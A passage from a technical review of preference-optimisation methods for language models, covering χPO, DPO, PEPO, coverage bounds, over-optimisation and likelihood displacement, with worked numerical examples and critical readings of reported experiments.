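Two later papers weaken the assumptions about the data. *Square χPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the logistic loss with the squared difference between the predicted preference and the label. This loss is bounded, which limits the effect of any one corrupted label, and a single-policy guarantee still holds when some labels are randomly flipped. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, point out that answers often come from other models. UltraFeedback, for example, includes answers from GPT-4, whose probabilities nobody outside OpenAI can compute. Their algorithm, PEPO, has a single-policy guarantee that doesn't require knowing the distribution the answers came from, but only when there are finitely many prompts and answers and the model is an unconstrained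 table of probabilities.

### Four answers and ten pairs

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference from DPO with one prompt and four answers. Two of the answers are so rare that a data set of n pairs may well contain neither. At n = 10, each of these two has a reference probability of 0.05, so the 20 sampled answers include neither with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%.

The model class corresponds to only two reward functions, which differ in which of the rare answers is good. If neither answer appears in the data, both functions fit the labels equally well, and the optimiser may pick the wrong one. The following table assumes that it picks the wrong one and that β = 0.1.

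| Answer | Reference probability | True reward | Fitted reward | DPO probability | χPO probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.723 |
| Rare and good | 0.05 | 1 | 0 | 0.00004 | 0.002 |
| Rare and bad | 0.05 | 0 | 1 | 0.937 | 0.259 |
| Common and bad | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.0003 | 0.016 |

DPO's probabilities are proportional to the reference probability times e^(r/β), where r is the fitted reward. This product is 0.5 × e⁵, about 74, for the safe answer and 0.05 × e¹⁰, about 1,101, for the rare bad answer. χPO multiplies the safe answer's reference probability by 1.45 and the rare bad answer's by 5.17, once Z is set so that the probabilities add up to 1.

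Always giving the safe answer would earn a reward of 0.5. The DPO model earns 0.032 and the χPO model 0.364, so their regrets (the reward lost relative to always giving the safe answer) are 0.468 and 0.136. The reference model's regret is 0.2, so DPO made the model worse and χPO made it better, though both used the same wrong reward.

Under DPO, both answers in the data lose probability, and the safe one falls from 0.50 to 0.06. This happens because the restricted model class extrapolates a high reward to an answer outside the data. Huang and colleagues compare the drop with the falling likelihoods seen in practice.

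However, using the same β for both methods favours χPO, because its penalty is stronger. If each method used its own best β here, the regrets would be about 0.165 for DPO (β ≈ 0.56) and 0.128 for χPO (β ≈ 0.15). Most of the difference at β = 0.1 therefore comes from a poor choice of β for DPO.

### What a lower bound adds

An upper bound for DPO that depends on all-policy coverage would not show that DPO performs worse than χPO, because a weak proof can make an upper bound large. For example, stopping χPO's proof after the second step leaves a bound containing C(π̂), which is an all-policy guarantee. The third step removes that coefficient without changing the algorithm.

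Showing that DPO itself causes the lost reward requires a problem on which it must lose a certain amount. The one-prompt example is such a problem only when β is at most 1/(2·log n), or 0.217 at n = 10. With larger data sets, a β just above this range works well. At n = 10,000 and β = 0.11, DPO would put 98% of its probability on the safe answer and have a regret of about 0.01, even with the wrong reward function.

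Huang and colleagues therefore add a second, equally common prompt, on which the safe answer is slightly better than the others. DPO needs a small β to favour that answer strongly, so no single β suits both prompts. For β up to 1/(2·log n), the regret is at least 1/16. For larger β, it is at least log 2/(16·log n), which shrinks very slowly as n grows. Both bounds hold with probability at least 6%, assuming the optimiser breaks the tie between the two reward functions the wrong way. On the same problem, χPO's regret is at most of order 1/√n.

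The proof shows that DPO has a worse rate in the worst case, but it does not show a large loss at ordinary data sizes. DPO's lower bound falls below 0.001 only with more than 6 × 10¹⁸ pairs, whereas a rate of 1/√n reaches 0.001 at a million pairs, ignoring constants. With 92,000 pairs, the number in the 2024 Pythia sweep, the lower bound for the larger values of β is only about 0.004 on a reward scale from 0 to 1. The problem also changes with n, because the proof makes the rare answers rarer as the data grow.

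A lower bound that holds for every offline method, such as the one in Kim and colleagues' work on on-policy coverage, can't separate the two, because it also applies to χPO. Lower bounds can also show whether an upper bound is tight. *LatentCP-DPO* (2026), a more recent pessimistic variant, includes a worst-case lower bound that matches how its upper bound depends on the number of unlabelled prompts.

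### Adding a supervised term to DPO

Another way to make DPO pessimistic is to add an ordinary supervised loss, which trains the model to give high probability to answers from the reference model. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Zhihan Liu and colleagues, 2024) derives this combination from a game. For each model, an adversary looks for a reward function that fits the labels but gives the model a low score. The best model is the one that scores highest against this adversary.

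That game is hard to solve when the policy is a language model. If the adversary chooses first instead, the best response has the same closed form as in the derivation of DPO, and the problem reduces to the DPO loss plus a supervised term. According to Huang and colleagues, the original game has a single-policy guarantee for general reward classes, but the reversed game is equivalent only if the class is convex, meaning it contains every weighted average of its members. Classes of neural networks are generally not convex.

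In the two-prompt problem, the class contains two reward functions but not their average. The two models they produce are the same except that the rare answers are swapped. Since the reference model gives both rare answers the same probability, the supervised term has the same value for both models, and adding it doesn't favor either one at any weight. The lower bound therefore covers DPO with a supervised term of any weight, including zero, which is plain DPO.

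Making the class convex changes the outcome because the class then includes the average of the two reward functions. In the ten-pair example, this average gives each rare answer a reward of 0.5. It fits the data as well as either function does, and any positive weight on the supervised term favors it over either one. At β = 0.1, the resulting model gives the safe answer with 83% probability and each rare answer with 8%. Its regret is about 0.002, compared with 0.136 for χPO.

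The two papers therefore don't contradict each other, because Zhihan Liu and colleagues prove their guarantee for the supervised term assuming convexity, and Huang and colleagues show that it can fail without that assumption. But a large network may be able to represent the average of two reward functions even if its class of reward functions is not exactly convex. Huang and colleagues' general statement that DPO with a supervised term is "insufficient to mitigate overoptimization" is therefore stronger than their counterexample supports for language models.

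### Preferences without a reward

All these guarantees assume that each answer has a reward. Without rewards, preferences can be circular, so there may be no best answer. A common alternative goal is a minimax winner, a model that no opponent beats more than half the time. Huang and colleagues prove that single-policy coverage is not enough to find a minimax winner.

Their proof uses an answer D that never appears in the data. Answers A, B and C all tie with one another, so each label is equally likely to favor either answer. In one possible world, D ties with A, always beats B and always loses to C, so always giving A is a minimax winner. In the other, D ties with B and always beats A and C, so always giving B is a minimax winner. The data cover both A and B well.

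The data have the same distribution in both worlds, so more pairs don't help a learner tell them apart. A learner that chooses A loses every comparison with D in the second world, and one that chooses B loses every one in the first. Shortfall is measured on a scale from 0, for a minimax winner, to 2, for a model that some opponent always beats. Every algorithm, including one that mixes the answers, has an expected shortfall of at least 1/8 in one of the worlds.

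With a reward, ignorance about D is harmless because the comparator's score doesn't depend on D, but a minimax winner has to withstand every opponent, including those missing from the data. The theorem doesn't apply to IPO's objective, where the opponent is always the distribution that supplied the answers. For minimax winners, Huang and colleagues give an iterative version of χPO whose guarantee needs stronger coverage, in which the data also cover a good reply to any model.

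### How large the bound is

The χPO paper does not estimate the size of its bound for a real language model. A rough calculation, which is not from the paper, is easy to make. Take a reward range R of 1, a comparator with a coverage coefficient of 2 and a model with a billion parameters of 16 bits each. The smallest V that Huang and colleagues say one can always achieve is 2R, so V = 2. The number of possible parameter settings is 2 to the power of 16 billion, which makes L about 1.1 × 10¹⁰. No model can lose more than 1 unit of reward, so the bound is informative only if

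n > V² · e^(4R) · C · L = 4 × 54.6 × 2 × 1.1 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 5 × 10¹²

This ignores the constant in front of the bound, which is 68 in the paper. Including it raises the requirement to about 2 × 10¹⁶ pairs. Even without it, 92,000 pairs give a bound of roughly 7,000 on lost reward, when reward ranges only from 0 to 1. For the bound to be informative with so few pairs, the model could have at most about 19 parameters.

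Setting β by the theorem would be no more practical. For the same model and 92,000 pairs, the theorem gives a β of about 3,600, again ignoring constants. At that value, the χPO optimum could not raise any answer's probability by more than 0.03%. Huang and colleagues used β values of 0.05 and 0.005 in their experiments.

Counting every parameter setting exaggerates the size of the class, since many settings produce nearly the same model. But even if the effective L were a million times smaller, the bound would still need almost 5 million pairs. The coverage coefficient of 2 is also generous. Because C is never less than e^KL, it limits the comparator's KL divergence to at most 0.69. A comparator at a KL of 10 has a coefficient of at least 22,000, which multiplies the required number of pairs by at least 11,000. A wider reward range also increases the number required. With R = 5, V = 10 and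 the original coverage of 2, the bound would need about 4 × 10¹⁹ pairs to fall below the full range.

Theorists would reply that such bounds are meant for comparing methods, not for making numerical forecasts. If DPO and χPO use the same data and similarly large model classes, L is about the same for both and can't be used to rank them. The comparison then depends on whether each bound uses the comparator's coverage or the worst coverage in the class. The proof also identifies the cause of the difference, which a benchmark score cannot do.

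This is a reasonable defence of the research, and the lower bound supports it by showing that DPO's disadvantage is not just a product of loose analysis. But the bounds rank the methods only by their worst cases, and the ranking on a particular data set may differ. The χPO optimum gives a more useful prediction. Its limit of 1 + R/β on probability ratios does not depend on the size of the model class or the number of pairs. Reducing β should therefore move the exact χPO optimum away from the reference model much more gradually than it moves DPO's, so a β that is too small should do less harm.

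## Coverage bounds tested on language models

Huang and colleagues tested whether a badly chosen β harms χPO less than DPO, using a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and about 93,000 preference pairs from TL;DR, a data set of Reddit summaries. They ran each method with three random seeds at two values of β. GPT-4o then compared the models' summaries of 512 posts with the summaries in the fine-tuning data.

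| β | Epochs | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% ± 1.3 | 55.8% ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% ± 0.6 | 50.3% ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% ± 1.6 | 38.0% ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% ± 1.6 | 14.7% ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% ± 2.3 | 3.4% ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% ± 0.8 | 0.5% ± 0.2 |

The ± figures are standard errors over seeds. The two methods tie at β = 0.05 and one epoch, which Huang and colleagues regard as a standard setup for DPO. The gap between them grows to about 6 points after two epochs and 10 after four, both several times their standard errors. At β = 0.005, DPO fails almost completely, while χPO still wins about half its comparisons.

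So χPO tolerates bad settings much better than DPO, but training with it doesn't produce clearly better summaries at good ones. Over the six settings, χPO's win rate ranges from 48.0% to 56.5%, and DPO's from 0.5% to 55.8%. Stopping DPO early might give slightly better results than the table shows, because in the runs evaluated every 250 updates it peaked after about half an epoch. The similarity of the two methods' best win rates agrees with the 2024 experiments of Tang and colleagues, in which all the tuned losses reached similar peaks.

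χPO itself declined at β = 0.05, from 56.1% after two epochs to 48.0% after four. The theorem gives no reason to expect this. It assumes the exact minimum of the loss, and longer training normally brings a model closer to that minimum.

### A modified link function

Most of these runs did not use the loss in the theorem. Large values of z, the ratio of trained to reference probability, could make training unstable, so Huang and colleagues replaced φ(z) = z + log z with

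φ(z) = z^α + γ log z

They searched over α = 1/4 or 1 and γ = 0.1 or 1, while DPO kept its usual loss. Their list of final settings gives α as 1.25 or 2, which presumably means 1 + α, the order of the corresponding divergence. If so, only the two-epoch run at β = 0.05 used the theorem's φ, and every run at β = 0.005 used α = 1/4 and γ = 0.1.

Huang and colleagues state, without writing out the proof, that the smaller exponent also gives a single-policy guarantee, at a slower rate. But the smaller exponent restrains the model far less. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.005, the optimum can multiply an answer's probability by at most 201 under the theorem's φ, about 1.6 billion with α = 1/4, and about 10^87 under DPO. The modified loss with α = 1/4 is still much stricter than DPO, but the runs with the largest advantage had little of the restraint that the theorem relies on.

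The shape of DPO's loss could also explain its collapse at β = 0.005 more simply, without appealing to how well the data cover good answers. To predict a label with 88% confidence, DPO needs βm = 2, which means a margin m of 400. If the reference model gives the preferred summary a log-probability of −60, raising its probability to 1 supplies only 60 of the 400. The other 340 must come from making the rejected summary less likely, by a factor of e^340. Under the modified χPO loss, the same confidence takes a rise of only about 24 in the preferred summary's log-probability, with the rejected one unchanged.

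The two four-epoch χPO settings in the table differed only in β, and the one with the stronger penalty had the lower win rate, 48.0% against 51.6%. This also fits poorly with the idea that the penalty is what limits over-optimization, although the gap is only about two standard errors.

### Equal β is not equal distance

For small changes to a model, the χ² and KL divergences are nearly equal. χPO's standard penalty adds the two with the same coefficient, so near the reference model it is about twice as strong as DPO's at the same β. Further from the reference model, the difference is much larger. As expected, Huang and colleagues measured a much lower KL divergence for χPO than for DPO at equal β, averaging over two of the seeds. χPO's robustness could therefore come just from staying closer to the reference model, which may also explain IPO's robustness in the 2024 Pythia sweep.

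Comparing χPO and DPO at equal KL divergence from the reference model would help separate the explanations, because the theory implies more than that staying close to the reference model is safer. Among all models at a given KL divergence, DPO's exact optimum scores highest on the fitted reward. χPO can outperform it at the same divergence only if the fitted reward is wrong where DPO's optimum relies on it more. The theorem addresses the case where these errors fall on rare answers.

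In the earlier example with four answers, ten pairs and the wrong reward function, χPO at β = 0.1 has a KL divergence of 0.63 and a regret of 0.136. DPO reaches the same KL at a β of about 0.27, where its regret is 0.210, slightly worse than the reference model's 0.2. If the same mechanism operates in language models, χPO should keep some of its advantage over DPO at equal KL. The Pythia experiment does not test this because it compares the methods only at equal β.

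χPO's theorem and Zhou and colleagues' version for corrupted labels both assume that the answers come from the reference model. The experiment also breaks this assumption, because the TL;DR summaries date from 2020 and the Pythia models, which date from 2023, cannot have written them. Fine-tuning on Reddit summaries brings the reference model closer to the data but does not make the two distributions equal.

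The guarantee can still hold when the reference model differs from the data source, but the bound may be weaker. If the reference model gives some answers K times the probability that the data source gives them, the coverage coefficient in the bound can grow by a factor of K. K can be large even when the two are similar, since a 10% difference in probability per token compounds to a factor of 117 over 50 tokens.

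### PEPO: pessimism through disagreement

Barla and colleagues designed PEPO for data whose source is unknown. It splits the preference pairs into L separate parts and trains one model on each part with a slightly modified DPO loss. After a correction that puts the models on a common scale, the combined model gives each answer a probability proportional to the lowest that any of the L models gives it.

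Suppose two models give three answers probabilities of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.1, 0.3). Taking the lower probability for each answer gives 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1, which become 0.75, 0.125 and 0.125 when rescaled to sum to 1. The answer the models agree on rises from 0.6 to 0.75, while the other two fall below their average of 0.2. Disagreement between models trained on different pairs thus serves as a sign that the data contain little information about an answer.

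Taking the minimum across the models can only remove errors that differ between them. In PEPO's language-model tests, the models share one frozen network and differ only in small sets of added weights, called adapters. If the shared network causes them all to make the same error on unseen answers, taking the minimum will not remove it.

Summing the minimum over every possible answer is infeasible, so PEPO draws an answer from one of the models and accepts it with a probability equal to the minimum divided by that model's own probability. In the example, it would accept 80% of draws. In practice, the acceptance rate fell towards zero during training, and one evaluation on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2 took about 80 hours on an A100 GPU. Barla and colleagues therefore ran most of their large tests with a faster version, which takes the minimum separately for each next token and needed about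 1.25 hours. Their result for this version bounds the lost reward by an estimation error, but they do not bound that error.

In the finite setting of PEPO's main theorem, with X prompts, A answers and N pairs, the lost reward is at most of order

√(C · e^R · X · A² / N)

leaving out logarithmic factors. C and R have the same meaning as in χPO's bound, except that C now measures coverage by the true source of the data. Lost reward in this theorem also counts the KL penalty.

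The modified loss is meant to fit a win probability of w/(n + 2) for an answer that won w of n comparisons, so three wins out of three count as 60%. Each model underestimates the true win probability at least about 25% of the time, and the chance that none of the L models does so is at most about 0.75^L. To make the minimum over the L models pessimistic for every comparison at once, with probability 1 − δ, the theorem uses L = 3.5 · log(XA²/δ).

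The published proof of this step is incomplete. It assumes that the fitted win probability of each pair can match the data independently, but a model has only one probability per answer, so the gaps between answers must add up. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each in two comparisons out of three. Leaving aside the cautious adjustment, a model that matches the first two results has a gap of ln 2 between A and B and a gap of ln 2 between B and C. The gap between A and C must then be ln 4, which predicts that A beats C 80% of the time instead of 67%. The theorem might still hold by another argument, but this proof doesn't establish it for three or more answers in general.

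The formula also requires far more models and data than are used in practice. With the earlier figure of 10^500 possible answers, it requires more than 8,000 models and more than 10^1000 preference pairs. The experiments used between two and four models. With three, the argument guarantees an underestimate for any given comparison only 58% of the time. Even in a small simulation with 20 possible answers, where the formula requires 32 models at δ = 0.05, Barla and colleagues got the best results with three.

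The theory works better as qualitative advice. It implies that L should be no larger than pessimism requires, because splitting the data further leaves each model with less data to train on. In the language-model tests, performance on both 7-billion-parameter models did get worse when L was too large.

### PEPO on models of 7 to 34 billion parameters

Barla and colleagues trained four models on UltraFeedback: Zephyr and Mistral with 7 billion parameters, Llama with 8 billion and Yi with 34 billion. DPO's win rate against the starting model rose for the first few epochs and then clearly dropped on all four. Once L was 3 for Llama or 2 for the smaller models, PEPO's win rate rose and then levelled off. The following table compares PEPO with two other pessimistic methods at each method's best epoch. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model judged the answers, and the standard errors are over prompts.

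| Method | Llama, 8 billion | Mistral, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| PEPO | 76.1% ± 1.5 | 87.2% ± 1.2 |
| χPO | 70.7% ± 1.6 | 82.8% ± 1.3 |
| DPO with a supervised term | 69.7% ± 1.6 | 72.4% ± 1.6 |

Picking the best epoch is fairer than comparing methods after a fixed amount of training, since it lets each one benefit from early stopping. But all the runs used one seed, so the errors don't include variation between training runs. Barla and colleagues also list only one setting for χPO, whereas Huang and colleagues searched over α and γ to get good results from it.

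The largest confound is that PEPO combines several models, which often improves predictions even when the combining rule is not pessimistic. Barla and colleagues tried a variant that averages the models' probabilities and subtracts η standard deviations. Its guarantee requires η = √(L − 1), where L is the number of models, or 1.41 for three models. In practice, a value of 0.1 worked better, which is close to a plain average. On Llama, this variant also had a higher win rate than the version that takes the minimum token by token. Averaging may therefore account for much of PEPO's lead, and the obvious control is a plain average of the same adapters.

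Another reason PEPO's curves are flat is that each of its adapters makes fewer updates per epoch than DPO. UltraFeedback has about 61,000 pairs, so at a batch size of 64 DPO makes roughly 950 updates per epoch. With three models, each PEPO adapter trains on a third of the data and makes about 320. After three epochs, it has made about as many updates as DPO makes in one, although it has trained on each of its own pairs three times.

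The cautious adjustment to the loss probably contributed little. In the theorem, this adjustment depends on the counts for each pair, but the experiments used a constant of 0.1 instead. At the start of training, the constant lowers the weight on a pair only from 0.5 to 0.475, and Barla and colleagues saw no substantial difference when they varied it.

They attribute PEPO's advantage over χPO to the origin of UltraFeedback's answers, which leaves χPO without its guarantee. They tested this on a problem with three answers whose average rewards are 1, 1.5 and 1. The data contain the best answer 93% of the time. When the reference model had the same distribution as the data, χPO and PEPO both did better than DPO, as the theorems suggest. They then kept the data but switched to a reference model that gives the best answer a probability of only 0.00025. PEPO still found the best answer, but χPO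 and DPO did not.

The second test is too extreme to be strong evidence about UltraFeedback. It used β = 0.001, at which χPO's exact optimum can multiply the best answer's probability by only about 495. Even with perfect knowledge of the rewards, χPO would give the best answer about 12% of the time. A β ten times smaller would remove this obstacle. The test does confirm that χPO measures uncertainty by the reference model's probabilities and goes wrong when those are a poor guide to the data, but it doesn't measure how far a fine-tuned Mistral or Llama model is from the mixture of models that wrote UltraFeedback's answers.

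### Stopping at the lowest validation loss

Stopping a single DPO run early would guard against over-optimization with much less compute. A common rule is to keep the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out pairs. Barla and colleagues found that this rule did not pick the best checkpoint. In their DPO runs, higher held-out loss was associated with higher win rates.

The shape of the logistic loss makes this possible. Suppose a model ranks 75% of held-out pairs correctly, and βm is u for those pairs and −u for the rest, with u positive. The average loss is lowest, at 0.56, when u = 1.1. If training then widens all the margins until u = 3, the loss rises to 0.80, above its starting value of 0.69, although the model still ranks the same pairs correctly. Validation loss can therefore rise because the model has become overconfident, while its own answers are still improving.

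This is evidence against one stopping rule, not against early stopping in general. Barla and colleagues' timings suggest that a developer can monitor answer quality during training, although they argue the opposite. One epoch of training a single 8-billion-parameter model took 3.6 hours, while generating and judging a full set of AlpacaEval 2 answers took about half an hour on one GPU, even with PEPO's slower sampling. A developer could therefore check answer quality once per epoch, provided the judge is a reasonable guide to what users want.

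### A χ² loss in another group's tests

Huang et al. and Barla et al. each tested their own method against χPO or DPO. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (Kim, Bae et al., 2025) proposes a different method, Bregman preference optimization, and includes a χ² loss only as a baseline. Bregman preference optimization changes how strongly each pair affects training but keeps the same exact optimum as DPO. GPT-4 judged the answers.

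| Test | DPO | χ² loss | Bregman method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, Pythia 2.8B, against preferred answers | 48.5% | 53.5% | 57.0% |
| Dialogue, Pythia 2.8B, against the starting model | 71.5% | 72.0% | 77.0% |
| TL;DR, GPT-J, against preferred answers | 47.0% | 46.0% | 61.0% |
| TL;DR, GPT-J, against the starting model | 63.0% | 60.5% | 71.0% |

With 100 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of up to 5 points, so the data do not show a clear difference between the χ² loss and DPO on either task. This is consistent with the tie Huang and colleagues found at DPO's ordinary setting. Kim and colleagues trained for one epoch at β = 0.1 for dialogue and 0.5 for summaries, so they did not test the small values of β and long runs where χPO had its large advantage.

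The diversity measurements are harder to reconcile with the theory. On the dialogue task, the entropy of the model's answers was 3.51 before preference training, 2.80 after DPO and 2.37 after training with the χ² loss. A loss that keeps a model closer to its reference than DPO does at equal β might be expected to preserve more entropy. Entropy does not measure distance, so this result does not contradict the KL measurements on the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, but it is a reason to repeat those measurements elsewhere.

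The evidence so far supports only the qualitative predictions of coverage theory. Knowing how the χ² penalty limits probability ratios is enough to predict correctly that a small β or extra epochs will hurt χPO less than DPO. The bounds are far too loose at these data sizes to predict the difference in points.

The theory has a mixed record at ranking methods. Huang and colleagues' analysis favours χPO over DPO with a supervised term, and χPO won by 10 points on Mistral but only 1 point on Llama, on data where neither method's guarantee applies. In Kim and colleagues' tests, the Bregman method scored higher than the χ² loss in all four comparisons. They had tuned its extra parameter, which may explain part of the lead. But the Bregman method has the same exact optimum as DPO, so coverage theory would not have predicted that it would win.

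## Predicting which training pairs lose probability

Coverage theory bounds the reward lost by a whole model, so testing it requires a judge of answer quality and many training runs. Likelihood displacement is easier to test because it affects individual answers. If a theory gives each pair a score before training, anyone can train on the pairs and check whether the preferred answers in the highest-scoring pairs lost the most probability.

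### When an update lowers a preferred answer

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, derive a condition that applies to any network. Let g⁺ and g⁻ be the gradients, with respect to the model's parameters, of the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers. A step on the DPO loss moves the parameters in the direction g⁺ − g⁻. If the step is small, the two log-probabilities change in proportion to

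preferred: ‖g⁺‖² − g⁺·g⁻

rejected: g⁺·g⁻ − ‖g⁻‖²

The first change minus the second is ‖g⁺ − g⁻‖², which is never negative, so the margin does not shrink. But the preferred answer loses probability whenever g⁺·g⁻ exceeds ‖g⁺‖², or equivalently when

cosine of the angle between g⁺ and g⁻ > ‖g⁺‖/‖g⁻‖

A cosine cannot exceed 1, so the preferred answer can lose probability only if its gradient is shorter than the rejected answer's. Suppose the preferred answer's gradient has length 2 and the rejected answer's has length 3. With a cosine of 0.5, the changes are +1 for the preferred answer and −6 for the rejected one, as intended. With a cosine of 0.8, they are −0.8 and −4.2, so both answers lose probability. If the preferred answer has the longer gradient, both answers gain probability when the cosine is high.

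Yuan and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 small with made-up pairs about the sentiment of short messages. When the answers were just "Positive." and "Negative.", the preferred answer gained probability. When both answers continued with the same words, such as "sentiment based on my judgement", the preferred answer lost probability, and it lost more when the shared ending was longer. The gradients for the shared words pointed in similar directions in the two answers, while the gradients for "positive" and "negative" pointed in opposing directions.

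The condition is accurate for small steps, but it adds little beyond calculus. Checking it for a pair requires two gradients over all the model's parameters, which takes most of the computation needed to train on that pair. It also holds only at one moment in training. *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (2026), which develops the same kind of condition, points out that a run may reach the desired regime only after an early stage. A useful prediction needs a quantity that takes less computation but still indicates how the two gradients are related.

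### How a moving hidden state shifts probability

Razin and colleagues look for it in the last layer of the network. A language model turns the text so far into a vector h, its hidden state, and each token z in the vocabulary has an output vector W_z. The token's score is the inner product W_z·h, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

log π(z) = W_z·h − log Σ e^(W_z′·h), summing over all tokens z′

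In a real network, the hidden state h depends on the weights of every earlier layer. Razin and colleagues simplify this by treating each hidden state as free parameters that gradient descent can change directly. Their analysis therefore depends only on the geometry of the vectors, not on the architecture.

Take one prompt and two answers of one token each. A small change Δh in the hidden state changes log π(z) by (W_z − W̄)·Δh, where W̄ is the average output vector, weighted by the tokens' current probabilities. With the output vectors held fixed, this is the linear-feature model from the discussion of convergence, so gradient descent moves h in the direction v = W⁺ − W⁻, and each token's log-probability changes at a rate proportional to

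W_z·v − W̄·v

A token gains probability if its output vector has a larger projection onto v than the average. The preferred token's projection is always larger than the rejected token's, but not always larger than the average. In the following example, v is (0, 1) and the average projection is 0.6 × 0 + 0.2 × (−1) + 0.2 × 2 = 0.2.

| Token | Output vector | Probability | Projection on v | Rate of change of log-probability |
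|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | (1, 0) | 0.6 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Rejected | (1, −1) | 0.2 | −1 | −1.2 |
| Third | (0, 2) | 0.2 | 2 | +1.8 |

The margin grows at a rate of 1 while the preferred token loses probability to a third token that is not in the data. Once h has moved a distance of 1, the preferred token's probability has fallen from 60% to 28%, and the third token's has risen from 20% to 69%.

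The theorem splits the preferred token's rate of −0.2 into three parts. The lengths of the pair's two output vectors contribute +0.8, the similarity between those vectors contributes −0.6, and the third token's alignment with v contributes −0.4. So displacement here comes from both the rejected token's similarity to the preferred one and a high-probability third token that lies in the direction of training.

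The same geometry suggests why probability can go to a word with the opposite meaning. Subtracting W⁻ from W⁺ removes whatever the two have in common, which in the example leaves v perpendicular to W⁺. For all six combinations of model and token pair that Razin and colleagues measured, the part of v perpendicular to W⁺ was longer than the part along it. For "No" against "Never" in Gemma-2B, the lengths were 3.14 and 0.16, so training that model to prefer "No" pushes the hidden state in a direction almost perpendicular to the vector for "No".

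The example trains only the hidden state h. Training the output vectors as well adds (1 − π⁺ + π⁻)‖h‖² to the preferred token's rate, where π⁺ and π⁻ are the probabilities of the preferred and rejected tokens. This term is never negative. The probabilities in the table require h to be about (3.3, 1.1), which makes the term about 7.2, enough for the preferred token to gain probability instead of losing it. Razin and colleagues prove that if only the output vectors are trainable, a preferred token trained on its own never loses probability.

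Displacement in the one-token case thus depends on how fast the hidden state moves relative to the output vectors. The theory uses the same step size for both. In a real network, a single update changes the hidden state through billions of weights, so their relative speed may be quite different, and the formula does not give it.

### Training on one prompt

Earlier papers attributed displacement to limited model capacity, large numbers of training pairs, answers with many tokens, or the supervised fine-tuning that usually comes first. Razin and colleagues removed most of these possible causes in their one-word tests. Each prompt asked whether the model would make a given statement. After one epoch of supervised fine-tuning, they trained each model with DPO for 100 steps on a single prompt, and repeated this for ten prompts per word pair. They discarded runs in which the loss rose at any step,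 which left at least five for each word pair.

The next table gives the largest fall in the preferred word's probability between any two steps, averaged over runs. The last column compares step 100 with the start of training. A dash means the preferred word was not among the three biggest gainers in most runs.

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Largest fall during training | Net gain by step 100 |
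|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | 0.18 |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | – |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | 0.84 |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | – |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | 0.86 |

The preferred word's probability fell by 0.21 to 0.96, so displacement can occur without any of the causes proposed earlier. Similar falls appeared in models that had skipped supervised fine-tuning. But in four of the six settings, the probability ended well above where it began. Those four would not count as displacement under the definition that compares a model before and after training. They fit the theorem, which concerns the rate of change at each moment and allows a word's probability to rise, fall and recover.

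The most alarming shifts were also often brief. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "Yes" rose by 0.40 in the first five steps. By step 25, nearly all the probability had moved to "no" with a leading space, which is harmless.

Replacing DPO with IPO should change only the speed of these movements, because the loss appears in the theorem only as a positive multiplier. The preferred word's probability again fell in all six settings, by between 0.01 and 0.87, with four of the falls at 0.15 or less. These smaller falls are weak evidence that IPO is safer, because Razin and colleagues used a learning rate ten times lower for IPO, which was unstable at DPO's rate.

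### A similarity score for whole answers

A longer answer has a hidden state at every position, and all positions share the same output vectors. An update that lowers the probability of a token in the rejected answer therefore also changes the probabilities of tokens in the preferred one. The theorem for longer answers keeps the one-token terms for the first position and adds, for every pair of positions, the inner product of their hidden states multiplied by a coefficient between −2 and 2. The coefficient measures how closely the model's prediction errors at the two positions agree.

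Razin and colleagues drop the first-position terms and set every coefficient to 1. Writing H⁺ and H⁻ for the sums of the hidden states over the preferred and rejected answers, this gives the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score:

CHES = H⁺·H⁻ − ‖H⁺‖²

A higher score predicts a larger loss of probability for the preferred answer. The formula replaces the gradients in Yuan and colleagues' gradient condition with hidden states, so computing the score takes only one pass of the starting model over the data.

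On average, a little over 69% of the coefficients were positive in the models and data sets that Razin and colleagues checked, so setting them all to 1 gives many of the rest the wrong sign. CHES also gives full weight to positions where the model predicts the token with certainty, although the error there is zero and the theorem gives those positions no weight. Finally, CHES cannot rank the pairs in the one-word experiments, because both answers have the same hidden state, that of the prompt, and so the score is always zero.

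Length also strongly affects the CHES score. Nearly all hidden states in current models have positive inner products with one another. In the extreme case where every hidden state is the same unit vector, a preferred answer of *a* tokens and a rejected answer of *b* tokens have a score of *a*(*b* − *a*). With 100 and 200 tokens the score is 10,000, and with the lengths swapped it is −20,000. One of the lowest-scoring pairs for Llama-3-8B had a 508-token recipe for crab bisque as the preferred answer and a 16-token answer with no recipe as the rejected one. A length-normalised version of CHES avoids this by averaging hidden states instead of summing them.

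### Ranking pairs in two data sets

Many papers before and after this one, including *DPO-Shift* (2025), attribute displacement to pairs whose two answers are too similar. Chen and colleagues point out in the ComPO paper that these papers measure similarity in different ways. Razin and colleagues compared three measures: the normalised edit distance between the two texts, the inner product of the answers' last hidden states, and CHES.

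They scored 5,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, then took groups of 512 from the bottom and top of the ranking and from the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. In three separate runs, they trained a new copy of the model on each group for one epoch and recorded the change in the average log-probability of that group's preferred answers.

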